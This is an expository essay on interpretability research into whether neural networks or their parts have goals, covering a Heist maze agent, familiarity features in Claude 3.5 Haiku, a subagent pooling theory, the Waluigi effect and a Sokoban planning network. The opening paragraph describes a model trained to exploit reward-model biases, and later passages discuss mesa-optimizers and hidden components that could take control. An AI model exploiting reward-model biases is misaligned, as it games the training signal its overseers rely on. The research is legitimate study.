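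When several influences on a model's answer add together, it can be hard to tell from the answer that there is more than one. Researchers examined a model trained, like the one in the auditing exercise, to exploit the biases of reward models, including one favouring chocolate in recipes. When they asked it for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features for reward-model biases raised this answer's score only slightly. Features for cooking in general, such as one for herbs, raised it more, because training had linked them directly to chocolate. Subtracting the bias features was still enough to change the answer to "vegetables". The model therefore had both a habit of mentioning chocolate and a more general tendency to exploit biases, which could not be distinguished from the answer alone.

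### One navigator with several targets

A system that pursues several goals might have a separate part for each one. Researchers at the University of Cape Town studied a small network that plays Heist, a game in which an agent must collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open locks on its way to a gem. The network has five convolutional layers and learned to complete nearly every maze.

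The researchers tested the agent in a maze with four arms and no locks, with a key or the gem in each arm. The agent could have gone directly to the gem, but it collected the blue key first in 93% of trials. They then added the same number to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer. With an offset of +4.8, the agent went for the green key in 94% of trials. With −5.8, it went for the red key in 52%. At these settings, the offset changed the agent's target but left most of its navigation intact.

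No part of the network seemed to be reserved for any one target. When the researchers ran the agent down the same corridor with a different object at the end each time, the same channels responded at different strengths. Their activity over a run was almost parallel, with average correlations of 0.96 in the third layer and 0.93 in the fourth. The researchers also trained sparse autoencoders, which might have found a separate feature for each object, but the objects shared features there too.

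The mechanism appears to be a form of gating by place. Strongly negative activations mark the regions that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. In one run, a channel's average activation rose from −12.6 to −0.8. A positive offset therefore makes the activations resemble those of a later stage in the game, when the blue key is gone and the green one is next. This explains the switch to green, but the researchers are less sure why a negative offset favours red. In the second layer, a positive offset of 0.3 favoured red, so higher numbers do not consistently mean later targets.

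Setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms sent the agent to the remaining arm every time, although the walls had not changed. The agent still avoided the zeroed arms after the researchers moved the objects around. This is better evidence than the offsets, because zero is within the normal range of these activations, while many of the researchers' other interventions pushed the network into states it would never reach in play.

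The experiments fit a description in which one set of channels guides the agent to whichever place is currently marked. This is simpler than describing four seekers that take turns, one each for blue keys, green keys, red keys and gems, as someone who watched only the agent's behaviour might. An agent can pursue four targets without a separate seeker for each. Some first-layer channels respond to only one kind of object, but a detector for blue keys could supply information without driving the agent towards them. Most of the results come from one saved copy of one network playing one game, so other networks may handle several targets differently.

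Researchers have also changed which rewards a transformer maximises by retraining small subsets of its weights. The transformer has 5 million parameters and plays a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. This result does not show that those weights contain an agent that wants the reward, because a part can determine the goal of a whole system without pursuing that goal itself.

### A default that familiar names override

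Language models contain clear cases of suppression. One determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about a person or says that it doesn't know. Researchers asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name they expected it not to recognise, and it replied that it could find no record of him. When they asked the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

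The researchers traced both answers to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active by default whenever the model replies to a user. Features for unfamiliar names, such as Michael Batkin's, make them more active. Features for people and topics the model recognises inhibit them, so Michael Jordan's name switches them off.

To test this account, the researchers strengthened the features for known answers in the question about Batkin, and the model named an apparently random sport. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies. But strengthening the features for unfamiliar names alone did not make it refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests the researchers had found only part of the mechanism.

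The evidence suggests that the features that inhibit the default respond to familiarity, which can be misleading. This counts against the natural description of a cautious part arguing with a helpful one. Asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. The features for known names were weakly active, and inhibiting them enough made the model decline to answer. A part that aimed to allow only correct answers would have had to check whether the model knew a paper by Karpathy, but the part that researchers found registers only familiarity, which often accompanies such knowledge.

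Other researchers found directions for known and unknown people in a base model, before chat training, and showed that these directions could make the later chat model refuse to answer or invent facts. The training that produced the assistant therefore seems to have repurposed an existing signal. "The model avoids making things up" may be a fair, though imperfect, description of what the parts achieve together, even though none of them needs to have that aim.

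### A shared workspace

Many parts can also act on the same information without communicating directly. In a transformer, every layer reads from and writes to the residual stream. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether some of the stream's contents have a special role. They were guided by global workspace theory, which holds that specialised processes in the brain run largely separately and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that many of them can read.

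Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that make the model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. Only a few of these directions are strongly active at once. When the researchers suppressed them, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning. Separately, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and removing the corresponding contents from the workspace largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that the workspace contents affect what the model does, not only what it says when asked.

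Such a workspace could help a model act consistently towards one goal even if no single part has that goal, just as a noticeboard can coordinate a household's chores without wanting them done. Finding an idea such as "leverage" in the workspace therefore shows that many parts can access it, but not that any part is plotting to gain leverage.

Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture. The model has no obviously separate input processors, and it broadcasts information within a single pass instead of through recurrent loops. It is also unclear whether its contents compete for entry as sharply as they are thought to in the brain. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They are from outside the company, but they discussed the work with one of its researchers while it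 was in progress, and the report changed partly in response to their queries.

### Agents as probability distributions

The examples so far describe how particular networks combine influences. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a general theory of how subagents could combine into a larger agent. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens. An agent that gives an outcome a high probability counts as favouring it. The agents combine by logarithmic pooling, which multiplies their distributions after raising each to a weight:

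P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · … · Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z.

The weights β sum to one, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities do too. This rule suits neural networks because adding contributions to the logits multiplies probabilities in this way.

An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. Its gain from joining the group is therefore

Δᵢ = (average of log Pᵢ when outcomes follow P) − (average of log Pᵢ when outcomes follow Pᵢ).

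Here are two examples with three outcomes and equal weights.

| First agent | Second agent | Pool | Change for each agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) | (0.90, 0.03, 0.07) | (0.908, 0.046, 0.046) | +0.006 |
| (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | (0.50, 0.10, 0.40) | (0.556, 0.222, 0.222) | −0.157 |

In the first pair, pooling lowers the probability of the first agent's second choice by about 0.024. About a third of this goes to the agent's favourite, from which it gains 0.019 nats, and the rest goes to its last choice, from which it loses 0.014. In the second pair, the shared favourite also becomes more probable, but each agent gains only 0.012 nats from this and loses 0.169 from the extra probability of its last choice. Two agents can therefore agree on the best outcome and still both lose by pooling.

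Lee and colleagues prove that when there are only two outcomes, neither of two agents with different distributions can gain without the other losing. Suppose one agent gives outcome A a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.8. With equal weights, the pool gives it 0.71. The first agent gains because it favours A and A has become more probable, and the second loses because it also favours A but A has become less probable. In general, the pooled probability of A lies between the two agents' own. Both could therefore gain only if the agent with the lower probability of A favoured A and the agent with the higher probability favoured the other outcome, which is a contradiction.

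Linear pooling takes the weighted average of the probabilities instead. It makes a unanimous gain impossible however many outcomes there are. The reason becomes clear when one averages the agents' gains using the same weights:

Σᵢ βᵢΔᵢ = −Σᵢⱼ βᵢβⱼ · KL(Pⱼ‖Pᵢ).

KL measures how much two distributions differ and is never negative, so the average gain is negative unless the agents are identical. Each agent in the table's first pair would lose 0.017 nats under linear pooling. Lee and colleagues compare the linear rule to choosing a dictator at random, since an agent may do very badly when another agent's preferences decide the outcome.

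Under logarithmic pooling with at least three outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every agent gains. But for some groups, no choice of positive weights lets every agent gain.

These theorems use "welfare" in a technical sense. Lee and colleagues treat predicting an outcome as favouring it, though a weather forecaster who gives rain a probability of 0.9 does not necessarily want it to rain. They take this idea from active inference, a theory in which agents act to bring about the observations they expect. They measure welfare by log-probability because training maximises it. But ordinary training rewards a model for giving high probability to text that people wrote, whereas their formula scores each subagent on outcomes that the pool itself would produce. The theorems hold for agents defined this way, but anyone who applies them to a network has to argue separately that the network's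 parts favour anything.

### The same agent divided in different ways

Lee and colleagues also prove, in their Theorem 11, that any distribution with no zero probabilities can be divided into any number of different subagents that pool to reproduce it. The next table shows three ways to divide the agent (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) into two equally weighted subagents. The last column gives what each subagent gains or loses when the agent joins the partner from the first pair above.

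| First subagent | Second subagent | Changes (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.804, 0.188, 0.009) | (0.888, 0.023, 0.089) | +0.038 and +0.013 |
| (0.973, 0.019, 0.008) | (0.692, 0.215, 0.092) | −0.290 and +0.290 |
| (0.020, 0.970, 0.010) | (0.9977, 0.0001, 0.0022) | −3.61 and −0.68 |

The agent gains 0.006 nats in every case, since dividing it does not change the pool. But in the second row one of its subagents loses, and in the third row both do. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that a whole can gain from joining a group while one of its subagents loses. So an arrangement that is good for a person in this sense may be bad for something one could describe as part of the person.

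The third row also shows why such a division can't reveal what a network contains. The agent gives its first outcome a probability of 0.90, but one of its supposed subagents gives the second outcome 0.97. Nothing about the agent's behaviour favours this division over the other two. Similarly, endless combinations of deposits and withdrawals could produce a bank balance of £100, and only the records can show which one did.

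For a network, the records would be measurements of its components, such as how much each attention head adds to each logit. These measurements would rule out most divisions, but they wouldn't determine the weights, which the theory needs to turn a contribution into an agent. If a head adds cᵢ(o) to the logit of outcome o, the corresponding agent is proportional to exp(cᵢ(o)/βᵢ), where βᵢ is the head's weight. The researcher chooses this weight, so the same measurement can imply a weak or a strong preference. If a head raises one word's logit by 1 relative to another's, the agent's odds in favour of that word are about 7 to 1 with a weight of 0.5 and about 22,000 to 1 with a weight of 0.1.

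### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues use the theory to explain the "Waluigi effect". Some people have reported that after developers train a language model to behave in a certain way, such as being helpful, users find it easier to bring out the opposite behaviour. The effect is named after the hostile counterpart of Luigi, a video-game character. In the theory, Luigi is a benevolent subagent and Waluigi is a subagent whose preferences oppose Luigi's.

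Suppose training raises Luigi's weight by δ but may change the model's overall distribution only by a small amount ε. Other weight changes must then cancel most of Luigi's extra influence, so either subagents that oppose Luigi gain weight or subagents that resemble Luigi lose it. If Luigi's profile has length 1, δ is 0.1 and ε is 0.04, these changes must cancel at least 0.06, ignoring small corrections. If Waluigi's overlap with Luigi is −0.5, its weight would have to rise by at least 0.12 to do this alone. But Waluigi would not have to gain any weight if the weight of a second helpful persona, whose overlap with Luigi is 0.6, fell by 0.1.

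Lee and colleagues consider a case where Waluigi is Luigi's only opponent and no other subagent loses weight, and conclude that Waluigi must become stronger. Taken literally, these conditions can't all hold. The weights always sum to one, so if Luigi gains weight and no other subagent loses any, Waluigi must lose weight, but then the model changes by more than the limit allows. The general inequality avoids this problem and implies a stronger Waluigi when the weight comes mainly from subagents that hardly overlap with Luigi.

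The theorem's prediction depends on the limit on change as much as on the weights. If training may change the model by as much as Luigi's extra weight would change it, nothing has to cancel that change, and the theorem doesn't predict a stronger Waluigi. Developers often limit how far fine-tuning changes a model, to preserve its abilities, but they also want its behaviour to change.

Another theorem shows that, to a first approximation, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone, under the same fixed limit on change. The result is about directions in a mathematical model, and treating it as a training recipe would be risky. Lee and colleagues state that their analysis is a theoretical baseline and does not identify mechanisms in any particular model. They use "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as convenient names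 for components of the probability model, which need not correspond to any circuit or to anything a person could interpret. The persona features described earlier are therefore not evidence for the theorem unless someone shows that they combine in the way the theorem requires.

### Sums, votes and vetoes

The rule a group of people uses to reach decisions likewise affects whether we can describe the group as having goals. The standard rule in welfare economics is to add up the members' utilities, giving each a weight. Lee and colleagues cite the economist John Harsanyi, among others, for this rule. A group that follows it ranks its options consistently and never prefers an option that is worse for every member. It may still choose an option that no member ranks first, as the network did when it chose the middle.

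Majority voting is less dependable. Suppose three parts of a system each judge whether a request is risky and whether the user lacks permission, and the system should refuse only if both are true.

| | Risky? | No permission? | Refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Part B | Yes | No | No |
| Part C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each part is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for refusing and rejects the refusal. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. If a network combined its parts in this way, a researcher who checked its overall "beliefs" one question at a time could find a contradiction that no part contains. Describing the whole as a rational agent would then give poor predictions of its behaviour, even if that description worked for every part.

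Giving every part a veto leads to a different problem. A system might have two subagents, one that wants warmth and one that wants quiet, and change rooms only if both agree. Room 1 is quieter and Room 2 is warmer. The system stays in whichever room it starts in, because one subagent always objects to moving. If someone makes Room 1 slightly warmer and quieter, but still less warm than Room 2, a system that starts in Room 1 accepts the improvement, but one that starts in Room 2 still refuses to move.

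No single score for the rooms explains this. If the refusals meant that the two rooms were equally good, the improved Room 1 would have to be better than Room 2. Still, nobody could lead the system through a series of moves that left both subagents worse off. Two subagents with vetoes are therefore a natural model of a system whose choices depend on where it starts. But a single agent that dislikes moving would make the same choices, so a researcher would have to look inside the system to tell the two apart.

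### Goals that only the whole has, or only a part

A whole has a goal that none of its parts has if it adapts its behaviour to keep reaching some end, while each part keeps following its own rule whether or not that helps. The Heist agent is a plausible example because it reaches the gem by different routes in mazes it has never seen, while the channels that researchers examined only mark places or register objects. To establish this more firmly, researchers would have to change what the agent's moves do, let it adapt or retrain, and check that no single part adjusts in the same way when tested separately. The last step matters because an untested part could be doing all the planning.

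The opposite case is a part with a goal that the whole doesn't share. Suppose a network contained a component that searched for ways to reach the corner of a maze and found new ones when researchers blocked the old ones, but other components almost always outweighed it. The mouse would look like a simple cheese-seeker. Anyone who inferred the parts' goals from the mouse's behaviour would miss this component, but it would also be wrong to conclude from the component that the mouse wants the corner. Since contributions add up, the component could still take control if it became stronger or the others became weaker, as the network in the first table switched to the left when part A tripled in strength. Nobody has shown that the maze network contains such a component, and one isn't needed to explain why the mouse heads for the corner in some mazes.

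## A full judgement worked through on a Sokoban-playing network

One game-playing network is now understood well enough to run all the checks on claims about a single channel and about the whole network. It plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design. The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, laid out like the board, and carries their values over from one move to the next. The designers gave the network no model of the game and no search procedure. It learned by reinforcement, with rewards for putting boxes on targets and finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. It solved 99% of new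 levels of ordinary difficulty. Making the player stand still for a few steps at the start gave the network more time to compute and raised its success on harder levels by about 5%.

### What researchers found inside

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a copy of the network and looked for its plans with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict one fact from a network's activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave it, if any, and another predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it. The probes were far more accurate when given the network's activations than when given the picture of the board. When the player had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate as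 the network kept running.

The researchers then tried to change the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's "never" direction along the short route and the direction for the long route's first step at the start of that route. An edit succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random directions of similar size.

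| Layer edited | Player's route | Player's route, random control | Box's route | Box's route, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The 56.2% in the first layer is less impressive than it looks, because random edits worked in nearly a third of cases.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained another copy and tested it on much harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49.3% of cases, but editing the player's direction worked in only 7.1%. These results probably differ from those in the table because Bush and colleagues used simple levels and edited the whole short route at every step.

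Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that one can read the plans of this second copy without probes. They classified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels, which store routes. In a "box left" channel, for example, strong activity at a square means that a box there will go left. To test the classification, they wiped what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps and let the network recompute those channels from the picture. Wiping all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Wiping a random 37 of them lowered it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

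The network builds its routes roughly as follows.

1. Filters that respond to boxes and targets write short pieces of route beside them.
2. Other filters, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these pieces one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. Weaker filters let a route turn by passing activity to the channel for another direction.
3. Walls produce negative values. The extension kernels carry these back along the route and erase part of it, so that another route can grow.
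4. Where two directions are active at the same square, each weakens the other until only the stronger remains.
5. Further channels pick out the direction at the player's own square, and this becomes the next move.

The researchers also found path channels and extension kernels in four more copies, trained from different starting weights.

### "This channel represents a planned push"

Channel 27 of the middle layer is one of five that the researchers label "box left". Saying that it represents a push implies that one can infer the push from its activity and that later components use this information.

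The main rival mechanical description is that the channel only registers where things are now. To test such labels, Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activity from five features of the current board and twelve features of future moves. The predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.86 for channel 27 and at between 0.53 and 0.74 for the other four channels. With only the current-board features, the average correlation across the five channels was 0.21. The channel therefore carries information about future moves that a simple reading of the board doesn't provide.

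It is less clear that channel 27 is a separate part. The other "box left" channels are spread over all three layers, and some path channels combine left with other directions. This duplication is useful because several layers can lengthen a route during one move. Some channels specialise in pushes more than about ten steps away, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square, each for a different time. Two of the five channels signal a left push with negative values, so reading a negative value as opposition would reverse their meaning.

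In 2025 the researchers edited box-movement channels to try to change the player's next move, and succeeded in 86.3% of 10,000 moves. This figure covers the box-movement channels as a group, so it doesn't show that activating channel 27 sends the box left 86% of the time. The count was also lenient, because an edit counted as a success if it could produce any of the alternative moves. In the 2024 study, a similarly lenient count raised the box probe's score from 49.3% to 82.5%.

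The word "planned" also assumes that the network plans, which needs its own evidence. "Represents a future push" would be slightly wrong too, because a path channel can hold part of a route that the network later abandons. A careful writer could say that channel 27 carries information about left pushes on the network's current routes, and that editing the box-movement channels usually changes the next move. The claim that these channels represent pushes can stay as a tested hypothesis about the group. For channel 27 alone, the evidence establishes that it carries the information, but not that the network uses it.

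### "This channel wants the box to go left"

Saying that the channel "wants" something is a much stronger claim. If the channel wanted the box to go left, it should favour other ways of getting the box there when the usual one is blocked.

The attention head in GPT-2 Small was ruled out as an agent because it lacked feedback, but this network does have feedback. It receives the board again after each move, so a channel's activity can affect that channel's later input. After a push, filters that detect the player and the boxes remove the completed step from the route. This removal doesn't show that a want has been satisfied, because completed items are also removed from a shopping list, which has no wants.

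A path channel is closer to a drive than the maze network's cheese-tracking channel is, because it specifies a move rather than the location of an object. But favouring a move at one square is much less than wanting boxes to go left. In one of Bush and colleagues' examples, the network was going to push a box straight down to a target until a new wall blocked the way. The new route took the box right, down, left and then up to the same target. The left push entered the route only after the wall appeared, and the five steps above explain this change without assuming a want. The example is only indirect evidence about channel 27, because it comes from the first copy of the network, where the researchers read the route with a probe.

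Taufeeque and colleagues tested how directions suppress one another in a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right. When they removed the filters connecting the two directions' channels, both routes stayed active. The suppression therefore depends on fixed weights between the channels. There is no evidence that a channel does anything to preserve its lead, so the suppression does not justify saying that the left channel fights the others for control of the box.

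A careful report should drop the verb and could instead say, "Activity in the box-left channels at a square favours pushing a box left from that square." This wording specifies the location without implying a general preference for left.

### "The network plans"

This claim is about the whole network, so it can't mistakenly ascribe to a part what belongs to the whole. Its truth depends on what planning requires. Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour, testing whether the network copes with new levels, learns from limited data and benefits from extra time. Bush and colleagues require the network to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues define search more strictly, as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the plan with the highest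 value.

The rival description is that the network has learned a large stock of reactions to particular layouts. Bush and colleagues' corridor levels are good evidence against it. In these levels, the player starts beside a box that it can push straight onto a target, but doing so blocks a corridor with another box and target at the far end. When the corridor was 2 squares long, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. To solve at least half, it needed two extra steps at 10 squares and three at 14. Building a route backwards from the far end would explain why longer corridors take more time, but a stock of learned reactions would not.

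Editing the network also gives direct evidence that it checks whether routes are possible. Taufeeque and colleagues made the negative values beside a wall positive, and the network drew a route through the wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, this kind of edit stopped the neighbouring piece of route from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Bush and colleagues often write that the agent "appears to realize" that a route won't work. At least where a wall is the obstacle, "realize" can be replaced with a description of negative values spreading back along the route.

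There is weaker evidence that the network compares how good its plans are. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a signal of each plan's value and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in their strict sense. Their later paper describes competing routes and a mechanism that selects the stronger one, but the stronger route is not reliably the better one. They set up a level with two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, although every step reduces the reward. It chose the shorter one when the longer had three squares left and the shorter had two. The network normally chooses short routes because they are complete sooner. The researchers had to create the unfinished routes by hand, so this doesn't show that the network often makes such choices in play.

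Nevertheless, the 2025 paper presents the network as proof that "agentic mesa-optimizers" exist. A mesa-optimizer is a learned system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The route-building is good evidence of the reasoning, but the goal is harder to identify. The 13-square route fits "connect boxes to targets" better than "earn as much reward as possible". Bush and colleagues found that their network also built routes in levels with no player, which they take as evidence that it searches for routes. This result also suggests that the network draws routes whenever it sees boxes and targets, whether or not it can use those routes. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in three of their five examples and kept the old route in the other two.

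A mechanical description also predicts some failures better than an intentional one. On boards much larger than those used in training, routes fade before they are complete. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the network's recurrent filters, which include the extension kernels, and it then solved a 40 × 40 level it had previously failed. Someone who knew only that the network aims to connect boxes to targets would not have expected that failure or known how to fix it.

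Some evidence supports the goal description when it is applied to the whole network. In the 2024 study, when the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the network, it usually formed a better one and followed it. One would expect this kind of persistence from a system with a goal, and no single channel has shown it.

The network can be described as building routes from boxes to targets, erasing routes that run into walls, and acting on those that remain, without reliably choosing the shortest. This is more careful than saying that it imagines the future, realises when a plan will fail and chooses the best one. "The network plans" is a well-supported hypothesis about Sokoban on Bush and colleagues' definition, but the evidence that it meets the stricter definition of search is incomplete. The explanation avoids the homunculus problem because none of the five steps requires a part that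 plans.

### Checks that remain incomplete

The published experiments don't show whether channel 27 has an effect of its own. To find out, researchers would have to edit it while leaving the other four box-left channels unchanged. They could then check for self-repair by removing all five and seeing whether channels that combine several directions compensate. If they do, researchers would still have to find out whether those channels respond to the missing route or simply receive less suppression.

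Nobody has changed what the network's moves do, for example by making "left" move the player right, to see whether a trained copy adapts. In the closest experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues studied "pacing", in which the player sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, although each step reduces the reward. Forcing the player to stand still for six steps removed about 75% of this early circling. When the researchers trained new copies that could stand still for a smaller penalty, those copies replaced much of the circling with standing.

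This shows that the network adapts to changed incentives through training, but not that it would do so once trained. The researchers call the pacing deliberate, and the plans do improve faster during it. But the player might also circle because no route is strong enough to determine its next move. Standing still would give the routes time to form, so this explanation also predicts less circling. It is therefore safer to say that pacing gives the network time to improve its plan than that the network paces in order to think.

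Researchers have also not compared how well a goal description and the route-building description predict the same unseen moves, so nobody can say how much either adds to the other's predictions. Both would currently fail to predict some of those moves. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan for no good reason.

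The check on training is incomplete too. The pattern of mutual suppression appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps, but that doesn't show whether any channel grew in a way that harmed the network's performance. Researchers could test this by slightly weakening one channel at a time in the saved copies and measuring the effect on reward.
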